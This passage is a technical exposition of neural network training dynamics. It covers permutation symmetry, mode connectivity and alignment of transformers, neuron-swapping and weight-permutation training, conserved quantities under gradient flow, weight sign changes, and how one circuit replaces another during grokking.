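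Before any relabelling, depth made a large difference to the barrier. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it was 0.02 between networks with one hidden layer and 0.89 between 18-layer ResNets. There are too many possible relabellings to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between separately trained networks with those between randomly relabelled copies of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two sets of barriers behaved alike. This fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, since two pairs of networks can have equally high barriers for different reasons. It does show that randomly reordering a network's neurons can create as high a barrier as training again from a new random start.

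Ainsworth and colleagues then searched for good relabellings directly. Their weight-matching algorithm takes one layer at a time and reorders its neurons so that their weights agree as closely as possible with those of the other network, repeating this until no layer changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it removed the barrier between two ResNets. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that this worked only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline and with a particular kind of normalisation. Later work dropped the normalisation requirement, but width still matters. In the tests in *BUMP* of 20-layer ResNets at ordinary and double width, large barriers remained after matching.

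More width doesn't always help, either. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. They found that as width increases, the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

Even if the conjecture holds, it describes only the solutions that training normally finds, not every good setting of the weights. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no relabelling connects by a low-loss line, though gradient descent doesn't normally find them. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the conjecture, which allows a new relabelling for every pair of networks, from a strong form, in which each network has a single relabelling that works with all the others. Evidence from pairs of networks supports only the weak form.

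A curved route may be easier than the straight line, as in the two-neuron example. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight path between two networks generally has low loss only if they shared the early part of their training or were aligned afterwards. Curved low-loss paths can connect networks that meet neither condition. But researchers use both endpoint networks to find these paths, whereas gradient descent starts with only one.

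Some barriers can't be avoided even by taking a curved path. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) analyses linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, with square, invertible weight matrices. The determinant of a square matrix is zero only when the layer loses information. Exchanging two neurons flips the determinant's sign, so every continuous path to the swapped network passes through a point where the determinant is zero and the network can't compute its function. Rotating three neurons, so that each takes the next one's place, is equivalent to two exchanges and keeps the sign, so there is a path to the rearranged network along which the loss stays constant.

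### Barriers between transformers

Aligning transformers takes more than relabelling heads and neurons, because their weights can change in other ways without affecting the output. For instance, rotating the coordinates of the residual stream leaves the output unchanged if the weights of every layer that reads from it or writes to it are rotated to match. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used gradient descent to find the transformations that gave the lowest loss along the line between two models. For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier along this line was 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 with relabelling alone and 0.00 with rotations included. For two small GPT-2-type language models, it was 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41 respectively.

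Li and Shen (2026) extended this to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They also transformed the weights inside each attention head and adjusted both models at once, instead of fitting one to the other. The table shows the barriers for a large image transformer and four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

| Alignment | Image transformer (ViT-Large) | Pythia 14M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
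|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Method of Theus and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Method of Li and Shen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The barrier remained low for Pythia-6.9B but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that the barrier depends on training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation as well as scale.

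The matching pairs each layer with the layer at the same depth in the other model, so a barrier near zero suggests that the two Pythia models do compatible work at each depth. If one model did in its third layer what the other did in its tenth, this kind of alignment should have failed. Pairs like these give no sign that training often distributes functions across layers in a way that only a swap between layers could fix, though two runs could share the same flaw. The higher barrier for OLMo-7B could reflect real differences in organisation, or the search may have missed the best alignment.

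In all of these results, a researcher computes the alignment after training and applies it in a single jump, so they don't give gradient descent a way to move from one arrangement to another. Some methods make a similar jump during training.

### Swapping neurons to shorten connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training to make small networks easier to interpret. It gives each neuron a position in space and charges for long connections, much as a brain pays for long nerve fibres in energy and volume:

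total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (connection length × |weight|)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a similar penalty applies to biases. Two neurons in a layer are no longer interchangeable, because the penalty is smaller when a neuron is close to the neurons it is connected to. Swapping them can therefore lower the total loss without changing any prediction.

Gradient descent weakens long connections, but it can get stuck with some still in place. The u·v example suggests why. Suppose a shorter route needs two new connections of length 1, with weights u and v, and using it would reduce the loss by c·u·v. The penalty on the new connections is λ(|u| + |v|), which exceeds that reduction while both weights are small. The total loss therefore has to rise by λ²/c, peaking when both weights equal λ/c, before it can fall below its starting value. For λ = 0.01 and c = 1 the rise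 is only 0.0001, but small downhill steps don't cross it.

The method therefore adds explicit swaps:

1. Train with gradient descent on the total loss for a fixed number of steps, 200 in most of the experiments.
2. Score each neuron by adding up the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
3. In each layer, select the k neurons with the highest scores. Most of the experiments used k = 6 or k = 30.
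4. For each selected neuron, calculate how the connection cost would change if it traded places with each other neuron in its layer.
5. Carry out the trade that lowers the cost most, if any does, and then resume training.

Testing only the highest-scoring neurons saves time, since trying every possible reordering would be far too slow.

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the method on a task with four inputs and two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. With a penalty on connection length but no swaps, some long connections remained. When they added swaps, the network separated into two visible parallel modules. Its test loss was slightly higher than after ordinary training but lower than with a plain penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

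Swapping made the layout clearer, but when the researchers deleted the smallest weights, networks trained with and without swaps had equally good trade-offs between size and accuracy, as long as both used the length penalty. The full method also lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 98.0% and raised the loss on one formula-fitting task about tenfold, though the loss remained small. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours.

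The method swaps one pair at a time, always within a layer. It can miss an improvement that requires several swaps if the first one alone would make the arrangement worse. It also cannot move a computation to another layer, because swapping weights between layers would change the network's predictions.

Liu and colleagues credit the idea of penalizing connections to earlier work that evolved tiny networks. Their own method trains mostly by gradient descent and uses discrete search only for the step that gradient descent cannot make.

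### Training by rearranging weights

Rearrangement can also serve as the main way to train a network. Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, noticed that in trained image networks, the lists of incoming weights of neurons in the same layer look almost identical once sorted by size. Most of what training had stored therefore seemed to lie in which connection had which weight. Their method, LaPerm, keeps each neuron's initial random weights and changes only their order:

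1. Store a sorted copy of every neuron's initial incoming weights.
2. Train normally for k steps with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.
3. Rank each neuron's current weights from smallest to largest.
4. Replace them with the stored values in the same ranking, and repeat.

Suppose a neuron starts with weights of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, and Adam changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The second weight is now the largest and the third is the smallest, so LaPerm rearranges the starting weights to match, giving 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5.

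On MNIST, this reached a test error of about 0.24%, slightly better than Adam alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy depended on k. Rearranging after every step worked badly, while rearranging once every 2,000 steps made training slow at first but gave the best final accuracy. Evidently a single update rarely changes the ranking enough to record what the network has learned.

LaPerm can also change which connections are active. If many of the initial weights are zero, reordering can move a zero onto an active connection and a non-zero weight onto an inactive one. With up to 70% of the weights set to zero at random, networks reached accuracy comparable to that of the full network. At 90% and above, accuracy fell sharply. In one run with 30% of the weights removed, training seemed to be failing for almost 20 epochs (passes through the data). When the learning rate dropped tenfold, accuracy on the training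 images rose from 10% to 95% within three epochs. Ordinary training would not usually go through such a long stretch of poor performance.

LaPerm's jumps reorder the incoming weights of a single neuron, which changes what that neuron computes, rather than swapping neurons or subnetworks. LaPerm relies on Adam to find the new order, so its search still depends on the gradient. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (Cai, Chen and Qiao, 2024) shows that a network with enough neurons can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired, even if its weight values are fixed and only their order can change. The result doesn't guarantee that training will find the right order.

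### Jumping along level ground

Symmetry teleportation moves the weights a long way without changing the loss, so that the following steps reduce the loss more. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022), Zhao, Walters and colleagues pause training, search for an equivalent setting of the weights with a larger gradient, move there and continue. A small step lowers the loss by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient, so the next step lowers it more when the gradient is larger. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) cites a standard guarantee that the drop is at least half that amount if the step size is small enough for the curvature of the loss.

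Suppose a network has two weights, a and w, that should multiply to 1, and its loss is ½(aw − 1)². At a = w = 0.5, the squared length of the gradient is 0.28. Multiplying w by 4 and dividing a by 4 leaves the product and the loss unchanged but raises the squared length to 2.26. It also increases the curvature, so a step size that was safe before may now be too large, and reducing it can cancel part of the gain from the larger gradient.

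In the 2022 experiments, teleportation sped up gradient descent and its variant AdaGrad on test functions, regression tasks and MNIST. *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration* (2025) reports that its version was effective on larger image datasets, time series and a language dataset, and with four optimisers, including Adam.

Relabelling neurons does not help teleportation, because it only reorders the entries of the gradient. Teleportation needs symmetries like the rescaling of a and w. Symmetries also cannot help at a point where the gradient is zero, because it is zero at every equivalent setting too. For example, if u = v = 0, multiplying u by 4 and dividing v by 4 leaves both at zero.

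*Level Set Teleportation* (2024) considers a broader search for large gradients among settings with the same loss, whether or not a symmetry connects them. From u = v = 0, such a search could set v to 1. The product u·v is still zero, so without a weight penalty the loss doesn't change, but the slope for u is now −c, so ordinary gradient descent starts to raise u. Changing v leaves the loss unchanged only because the neuron was idle. If the neuron were already in use, changing its outgoing weight would alter the network's output.

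## What gradient descent keeps fixed

In some networks, gradient flow preserves certain combinations of weights regardless of the data. Training can then reach only part of the landscape, even if the loss is lower elsewhere, and some swaps become impossible.

### The balance between incoming and outgoing weights

A ReLU neuron with no bias, incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a adds a·relu(w·x) to the network's output, where w·x is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Doubling every weight in w and halving a leaves this contribution unchanged, so the loss is flat along this kind of rescaling and the gradient has no component in that direction.

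The slopes show what follows. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on one example. Then

∂L/∂a = average of e·relu(w·x)

∂L/∂w = average of e·a·relu′(w·x)·x

where relu′ is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. Multiply the first slope by a, and take the weighted sum of the second with w. Both results equal the average of e·a·relu(w·x), because relu′(z)·z = relu(z). Under gradient flow, a² changes at the rate −2a·∂L/∂a and the squared length of w at the rate −2w·∂L/∂w. These rates are equal, so the difference

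C = a² − |w|²

stays constant. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, trace this result to work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. A bias counts as one more incoming weight.

Suppose a neuron starts with a = 2 and w of length 1, so C = 3. If training doubles the length of w, a² rises to 7 and a to about 2.65. If w shrinks towards zero, a falls towards √3, about 1.73, so it can never reach zero and become negative.

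Two neurons with different values of C cannot swap weights exactly, but they may still be able to swap functions. A neuron's function depends on the direction of w and the product of a and |w|. A neuron with C = 0 can compute the same function as the one above if a and |w| are both √2, and a neuron with C = −3 can do so if a = 1 and |w| = 2. Nurisso and colleagues prove that such a rescaling always exists if a and w are both nonzero.

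The sign of a is a stricter limit, because gradient flow cannot change it when C is positive. If neuron A raises the output, neuron B lowers it, and both have positive C, they can never swap roles, regardless of the loss along the way.

When C is negative, a can pass through zero, but w cannot reach zero. With several inputs, w can still rotate to any direction, but with one input it is a single number and cannot change sign. When C is zero, as for both neurons in the two-neuron example, a and w can be zero only at the same time. The gradient is also zero there, so gradient flow never gets past that point.

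In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tested the balanced case with a single five-input ReLU neuron trained to imitate another neuron whose outgoing weight was positive. Whenever the trained neuron's own outgoing weight, a, started negative, it stayed negative, at step sizes of both 0.001 and 0.01. The researchers then replaced each weight with the product of two trainable numbers, which lets weights near zero move faster and upsets the balance between a and w. With this change, a became positive every time.

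### Separate regions of reachable weights

In a network with one hidden layer, two or more inputs and a single output, every neuron with positive C keeps its sign throughout training. Nurisso and colleagues show that h such neurons divide the reachable weights into 2ʰ separate regions, one for each combination of signs. Many of these regions contain the same functions, because reordering and rescaling the neurons turns one region into another. Only the number of positive signs matters, which leaves h + 1 distinct regions. Ten such neurons therefore give 1,024 regions, of which 11 are distinct.

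With two outputs, the obstruction disappears. The neuron has two outgoing weights, and the law fixes the difference between the squared lengths of its lists of incoming and outgoing weights. An outgoing list of (2, 0) can turn through (0, 2) to (−2, 0) while its length stays at 2. Each weight can pass through zero as long as the other grows to keep the length the same.

Nurisso and colleagues showed the effect of the obstruction by training two hidden neurons to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, which requires at least one negative outgoing weight. Training failed when both outgoing weights started positive and both neurons had C = 0.1, but when one neuron had C = −0.1 instead, its outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the function.

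In another experiment, networks with two to nine hidden neurons learned to classify breast tumours, with 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss fell as more neurons were free to change sign. The number of free neurons mattered more than their share of the layer.

Standard starting weights make this obstruction unlikely in large networks. Under Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme for ReLU networks, the squared length of w averages 2, while a² averages 2 divided by the number of hidden neurons. With 512 hidden neurons and one output, a² is typically about 0.004, which is far too small to make C positive if the neuron has many inputs. With very few inputs, w is sometimes short enough by chance to make C positive, and wider networks are more likely to have at least one neuron with a permanent sign.

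*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to ReLU networks with any loop-free wiring. For each hidden neuron, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant. The paper compares the squared weights to fluid flowing through pipes, with each hidden neuron adding or removing a fixed amount. The reachable weights form a single region if the flow could still balance at every hidden neuron after any one pipe was removed. If the flow cannot balance without a certain pipe, that pipe's weight can never pass through zero.

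Separate regions can therefore arise only at bottlenecks, which are neurons with a single incoming or a single outgoing connection. In an ordinary layered network with more than one neuron in each hidden layer, bottlenecks can occur only next to a single input or a single output. A feedforward neuron in a language model writes to hundreds or thousands of coordinates of the residual stream, so it isn't a bottleneck.

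In less regular wiring, neurons further back can prevent a weight from changing sign. The 2026 paper gives an example with three hidden neurons. The last one has larger incoming than outgoing weights, so considered alone, its outgoing weight could change sign. But the combined balance of all three neurons also matters, and it depends on one adjustable starting weight. When this weight started at 1, the last neuron's outgoing weight could not change sign and training failed. When it started at √3, above the threshold of √2, training succeeded.

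In the u·v example, an idle neuron with both weights at zero stayed idle. The 2026 paper proves the same for whole groups of neurons. Once every weight connecting a group to the rest of the network is zero, gradient flow cannot reconnect the group. It also cannot disconnect a working group in finite time.

### Finite steps, noise, weight decay and Adam

With a finite step size η, the balance shifts a little at every update. Because a·∂L/∂a equals w·∂L/∂w, the terms proportional to η cancel, and what remains is

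new C = old C + η²·((∂L/∂a)² − |∂L/∂w|²)

Suppose the term in brackets never exceeds 0.01 in size. With η = 0.01, C then drifts by at most 0.01 over 10,000 steps, which hardly matters if C started at 3. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves more generally that, for gradient descent with random batches, the drift grows at most in proportion to η² times the number of steps. The drift stays bounded if the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the step number.

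Random batches do not break the law by themselves. The two products are equal for every example, and therefore for any batch, so only the finite step size causes drift. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) concludes more generally that the symmetry keeps the noise out of the directions in which the conserved quantity would change.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, does change C. If it pulls each weight towards zero at a rate of λ times its value, then

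C(t) = C(0)·e^(−2λt)

If C starts at 3 and λ = 0.01, C halves about every 35 units of time. Under gradient flow, C never reaches zero, so a still cannot change sign. But the lowest value a can take, √C, keeps shrinking, and eventually a single finite step may carry a across zero.

Penalties can also create spare capacity. In the 2026 experiments on the tumour data, a penalty designed to disconnect neurons cut off about 18 of 20 hidden neurons in a network with one hidden layer. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights had a similar effect, but the penalty on squared weights left all 20 active.

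Adam removes the constraint. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the two products no longer match, even for infinitely small steps. If the gradient keeps pushing a down from 2, Adam with a step size of 0.001 lowers it by roughly 0.001 per step, so a crosses zero after about 2,000 steps, whatever happens to w. Since developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, the sign obstruction has little direct bearing on them.

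### How close two neurons can come

A different constraint comes from permutation symmetry and does not require ReLU. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are all its incoming and outgoing weights. Let D be the distance between two neurons in the same layer before an update and D′ the distance after it. Then

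(1 − ηK)·D ≤ D′ ≤ (1 + ηK)·D

Moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most K times that distance. For gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss.

The proof works by swapping the two neurons, which moves the weights by √2·D. By symmetry, this also swaps their gradients, so the full gradient changes by √2 times the difference between those two gradients. That change is at most K times the distance the weights moved, so the two neurons' gradients differ by at most K·D. One step moves each neuron by η times its gradient, so the distance between the neurons changes by at most ηK·D.

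If K = 100 and η = 0.001, the distance between two neurons can shrink or grow by at most 10% per step. It can never reach zero, so distinct neurons never merge completely. But the guarantee is weak over long training. After 1,000 steps, the lower limit is about 10⁻⁴⁶ of the original distance, and ordinary computer arithmetic would usually treat neurons that close as identical.

At the critical step size, η = 1/K, the lower limit drops to zero and distinct neurons can merge. Identical neurons stay identical at any step size. Yang and colleagues therefore describe training above the critical step size as a process of simplification, in which the network can lose distinct neurons but not regain them.

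In practice, the sharpness during training often exceeds the value at which merging becomes possible. At the edge of stability it is about 2/η, twice that value.

Large steps can also carry neurons past each other. Suppose two neurons have one weight each, p and q, and the loss is (K/4)(p − q)². A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the gap p − q by 1 − ηK. If ηK = 1, the neurons merge, and if ηK = 1.5, the step multiplies the gap by −0.5, so the neurons change order without ever being equal.

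### Testing the theorem

Yang and colleagues first trained small networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each network had one or two inputs and one output, so its neurons could be plotted as points in two or three dimensions. Before training, they arranged these points in a shape with two holes. Training with small steps stretched and bent the shape but left the holes intact, while training with large steps could destroy them.

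The usable range of step sizes was narrow. In two dimensions, the neurons barely moved at 0.002 and the loss diverged at 0.004. In three dimensions, the "small" and "large" step sizes for gradient descent were 0.0008 and 0.0009. The pictures illustrate the theorem, but they are a poor guide to how sharp the transition would be in an ordinary network.

In a test on MNIST, researchers trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that started on the surface of a sphere. They counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in the cloud of neurons, averaging over ten runs. Under gradient descent, the counts stayed the same with a step size of 0.02 but changed with a step size of 0.5. Both networks learned to classify the digits, so the neurons had moved even with the smaller step. With Adam at a very small step size, the counts stayed the same at first, then changed as the curvature rose.

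These experiments used smooth neurons because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when an example switches a neuron on or off, so no finite K holds for every pair of settings. The conservation law and the distance theorem therefore apply most cleanly to different kinds of network.

The distance theorem is less sensitive to the details of training. It still holds with random batches, because both neurons are trained on the same batch, but K must then bound the curvature on every batch. It also holds with weight decay, which treats all neurons in the layer alike. For Adam, Yang and colleagues prove only that the update respects permutation symmetry, so neurons stay identical if both their weights and their running gradient averages match. If only the weights match, the different averages can make the neurons diverge again.

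### Passing round instead of through

Under gradient flow, neurons with one weight each keep their order on a line, as the example from Şimşek and colleagues showed. The inequality implies that they also keep their order under finite steps below the critical size, because each update changes the gap between two neurons by less than the gap itself.

Neurons with two or more weights can still move around each other. Under the inequality, the line between two neurons can turn by up to 5.7 degrees per step at ηK = 0.1. Half a turn takes at least 32 steps, after which the neurons have changed places without coming close to merging.

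For a network of ordinary size, the theorem about shapes means only that distinct neurons stay distinct. Holes and surfaces have an exact meaning only for an infinitely wide layer, where the neurons can fill a continuous shape. In a finite layer the neurons are separate points, and whether they form a hole or a surface depends on how close two points must be to count as neighbours.

A simpler argument shows that gradient flow can never exchange two neurons and leave the rest of the network as it was. Such an exchange would leave the loss unchanged, but gradient flow lowers the loss whenever it moves. It could still exchange the neurons' roles if the rest of the network improved at the same time, and neither theorem rules that out in general.

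### How far weights move in very wide networks

In some very wide networks, neurons hardly move at all. Consider a layer of n neurons whose starting weights are all around 1 in size, with

output = (1/√n)·Σ aᵢ·relu(wᵢ·x)

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. If every outgoing weight aᵢ moves by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, each neuron changes the output by about 1/n, and the n changes add up to about 1. The same reasoning applies to the incoming weights, so each weight needs to move by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons.

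In the lazy regime, the network learns by adding up tiny adjustments to its weights, and what each neuron responds to stays almost the same as at the start. If the starting weights follow a standard normal distribution, two neurons differ by more than 1 on average in each weight, so adjustments this small can't make them swap. Few weights change sign either, because only about 0.8% start within 0.01 of zero.

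Replacing 1/√n with 1/n in the formula gives the feature-learning regime, provided the learning rate grows with the width to match. A change of size Δ in every outgoing weight now changes the output by only about Δ, so the weights have to move by about 1 to change the output by about 1, however wide the layer is. This movement lets neurons turn towards useful patterns in the data and take on new roles.

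Whether a network's organisation stays fixed therefore depends on how its output and learning rate are scaled, as well as on its width. According to Yang and colleagues, the standard theories of both regimes describe training below the critical step size. These theories may therefore not account for the merging that larger steps allow, even where features change a great deal.

### How often weights change sign

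Counting the weights that change sign shows how far training moves a network from its starting point. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a 12-block transformer with Adam for 5,000 steps on an artificial next-token task. If the signs had become unrelated to their starting values, half of them would have differed. The actual share usually stayed well below half throughout training.

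Their explanation is that a weight has to come close to zero before it can change sign, and few weights do. Let h be the probability that a weight ever enters a narrow band around zero, and g an upper limit on the probability that it returns after leaving. If single steps are too small to jump across the band, then

probability of at least k sign changes ≤ h·gᵏ⁻¹

With h = 0.2 and g = 0.1, for instance, at most 20% of weights change sign once, 2% twice and 0.2% three times. The theorem applies to any optimiser whose steps and returns to the band meet these conditions, including Adam.

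Sakai and Ichikawa also trained models with 31 million to 12.9 billion parameters. The estimated share of weights that changed sign at least once fell by nearly a factor of ten from the smallest model to the largest. But each run lasted only 1,000 steps and used one short passage of Shakespeare at a time. The starting weights were typically about 0.02 in size and the learning rate was 0.0003, so about 70 steps in the same direction would have brought a typical weight to zero, but little in such short runs would have pushed most weights that far. A full training run might give a different trend.

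Gadhikar and colleagues found far more sign changes in ResNet50, a large image-recognition network, trained on the ImageNet photo collection with methods that remove 90% of the weights. About half of the signs differed from their starting values, as would be expected by chance. The signs changed mostly in the first ten epochs and were largely stable afterwards.

The researchers then retrained sparse networks with the same remaining connections, keeping either the learned signs or the learned sizes of the weights and choosing the other at random. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for three methods of removing weights. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training a subset, RigL rewires the network as it trains, and STR learns a threshold below which weights become zero.

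| Starting weights | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Learned signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Both random | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

Starting with the right signs restored full accuracy, while starting with only the right sizes helped little. Sparse networks that started with random signs and sizes kept changing signs late in training but did not find an equally good arrangement.

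Spare connections seem to help weights change sign. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) recorded the phase of training in which each weight last changed sign. In a method that periodically rewires the network, late sign changes occurred mainly during the rewiring phases rather than while a sparse set of connections was fixed. This fits the geometry described above, since extra weights let a neuron turn instead of passing through zero.

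The two sets of measurements are hard to compare. Sakai and Ichikawa counted all the weights in short transformer runs, while the ResNet50 figures come from sparse networks trained for much longer. The weights that survive pruning may also be the ones that moved most.

Sign changes also put a rough limit on how many neurons have swapped weights. Two unrelated neurons agree on the signs of about half their weights, so swapping them changes about half the signs in each. If only 10% of the signs in a layer have changed, no more than about 20% of its neurons can have swapped. If about 50% have changed, all of the neurons could have swapped, but the figure would be the same if they had instead learned weights unrelated to their starting ones.

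## How one computation can gradually replace another

A network can also reorganise without exchanging anyone's weights, by relying less on one computation and more on another. Suppose it contains two computations, A and B, that can do the same job, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

output = α·A(x) + β·B(x)

At first α = 1 and β = 0, so the output comes entirely from A. Training could raise β and lower α until the output comes entirely from B. If A and B both give the right answer on every training example, the loss is zero wherever α + β = 1, so there is no loss barrier between the two arrangements.

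There is no slope either. Write y for the correct output and let the loss be the average of ½(y − output)². Then

∂loss/∂α = −average of (y − output)·A(x)

∂loss/∂β = −average of (y − output)·B(x)

Each slope is the remaining error times the computation's output, averaged over the examples. Once A leaves no error, the slope for β is zero, however good B is. The slopes for the weights inside B are also zero, because they contain the same error as a factor.

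If A is slightly too weak, with α = 0.9, both weights receive the same gradient and rise at the same rate. Training stops at α = 0.95 and β = 0.05. B can replace A only if something favours B over A.

### What can favour B

B gains an advantage if A makes errors that A cannot correct. Suppose the right answer is 1 on each of ten examples. B outputs 1 on all of them, while A outputs 1 on nine and 0 on the tenth. The loss is

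½·[0.9·(1 − α − β)² + 0.1·(1 − β)²]

At α = 1 and β = 0, the tenth example gives the loss a slope of −0.1 in β, so β starts to rise. The output on the other nine examples is then slightly too large, which pushes α down. The only point with zero loss is α = 0 and β = 1, and gradient flow reaches it without the loss ever rising. A single example that A gets wrong is therefore enough to make B replace A on all ten, although the exchange is slow and takes about 14 units of time to get halfway.

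A penalty on large weights can favour B even when A makes no errors. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally strong outputs with smaller weights. Suppose that at full strength A needs a total squared weight of 4 and B needs 1. The squared weight needed at partial strength depends on how many layers of weights multiply together to set the strength. The table shows what happens when α + β stays at 1.

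| Layers | Penalty | Lowest point | Path from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4α² + β² | α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | Downhill to a mixture |
| 2 | 4α + β | α = 0, β = 1 | Downhill all the way |
| 3 | 4α^(2/3) + β^(2/3) | α = 0, β = 1 | Rises from 4 to 4.02, then falls to 1 |

With three layers, the penalty creates a small barrier, as in the three-weight example earlier. B has to reach about 1.5% of full strength by some other means before the penalty starts to help it grow. Varma and colleagues likewise find that weight decay can leave either a mixture of circuits or only the one with the smaller penalty, depending on how the penalty grows with circuit strength.

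In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proves a more general result for smooth networks trained by gradient flow on squared error. Near the set of weights with zero loss, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to that set. Only a very small weight penalty then moves the network along the set, in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest.

Musat illustrates this with a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach about (0, 2) within ten steps. These weights fit the example but do not implement addition. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves them to about (1, 1), and the model can then add any two numbers. Weaker weight decay keeps the loss closer to zero during this move but makes it slower.

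Noise is less dependable. Random batches produce no noise in the gradient once every error is exactly zero. Classifiers and language models never quite reach that point, because their usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. Strong batch noise can merge neurons, so it could help B if B needs fewer distinct neurons than A, but it would hinder B if B needs more.

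### Replacement or pruning

In *Hypothesis*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) argued that gradient descent favours general circuits because more training examples reinforce them. A circuit that memorises one example gets a useful signal only from that example.

The A-and-B model supports this when both circuits are ready for use. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with its own memorising circuit, plus one general circuit that handles them all. If every circuit starts at strength zero and all are equally easy to strengthen, the general circuit ends at 0.99 and each memorising circuit at 0.01. But the network would then generalise from the start, without a memorising phase.

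Varma and colleagues produce the delay by making the general circuit slow to learn. In their simulation, the strength of each circuit is the product of two trainable numbers, and the numbers for the general circuit start much smaller. The general circuit begins to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaces the memorising circuit. If the general circuit needs larger weights than the memorising one to produce the same output, it never grows. If both learn equally fast, there is no delay.

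In the discussion under Pope's essay, Rohin Shah argued that if the memorising circuit already gave the right answers a probability of about 1, the gradient would be close to zero and the network would stop changing, at least without weight decay. Since the network does change, he concluded that the memorising circuit must give the right answers a lower probability.

Another reader compared the problem to metals, in which small crystals often fail to merge into one large crystal because the energy barrier is too high, even though merging would lower their energy. Removing a circuit the network relies on would similarly reduce accuracy. A third participant replied that a network with so many weights almost always has some way to adjust them that weakens the old circuit and strengthens the new one without much harm. The sceptic answered that training makes weights depend on one another, and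 gave the example of a hardware multiplier. It is hard to see how small changes could turn one multiplication method into a quite different one without producing designs that fail along the way.

The reply was that a network could compute a weighted sum of methods A and B, then shift the weight from A to B. The sceptic objected that this is pruning A + B down to B, not moving from A to B. The person who had suggested the weighted sum also doubted that a network would develop two multiplication methods at once.

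The objection is correct that the formula assumes B already exists. The argument from the number of weights fails when A fits the training data perfectly, because every slope of the loss is then zero, however many weights the network has. The hardware example shows that changing a single connection does harm, but gradient descent can change all the weights at once and can use spare capacity to build B. Experiments are needed to show whether a network does build B while A is still working.

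### Grokking

Some small networks learn their training examples perfectly but only start to get new ones right after much more training, a pattern called grokking. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, often with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network can memorise the sums it sees, or it can learn a general method that represents numbers as positions on circles and combines them using trigonometry.

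*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) followed both computations inside a network. One measure keeps only the wave frequencies that the final method uses, and so shows how well the new circuit works alone. Another removes those frequencies and shows how well the network manages without it. Training went through three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data. The frequencies of the final method were not yet in use.
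2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the new circuit formed. The loss stayed flat on both training and test data, while the sum of squared weights fell.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed the memorised solution, and only then did it do well on new sums.

The last phase is pruning, as the sceptic described. But during the 8,000 epochs before it, the network was building the new circuit while the old one still produced the answers. The random starting weights may have slightly favoured some frequencies, but they did not contain a finished version of the new circuit.

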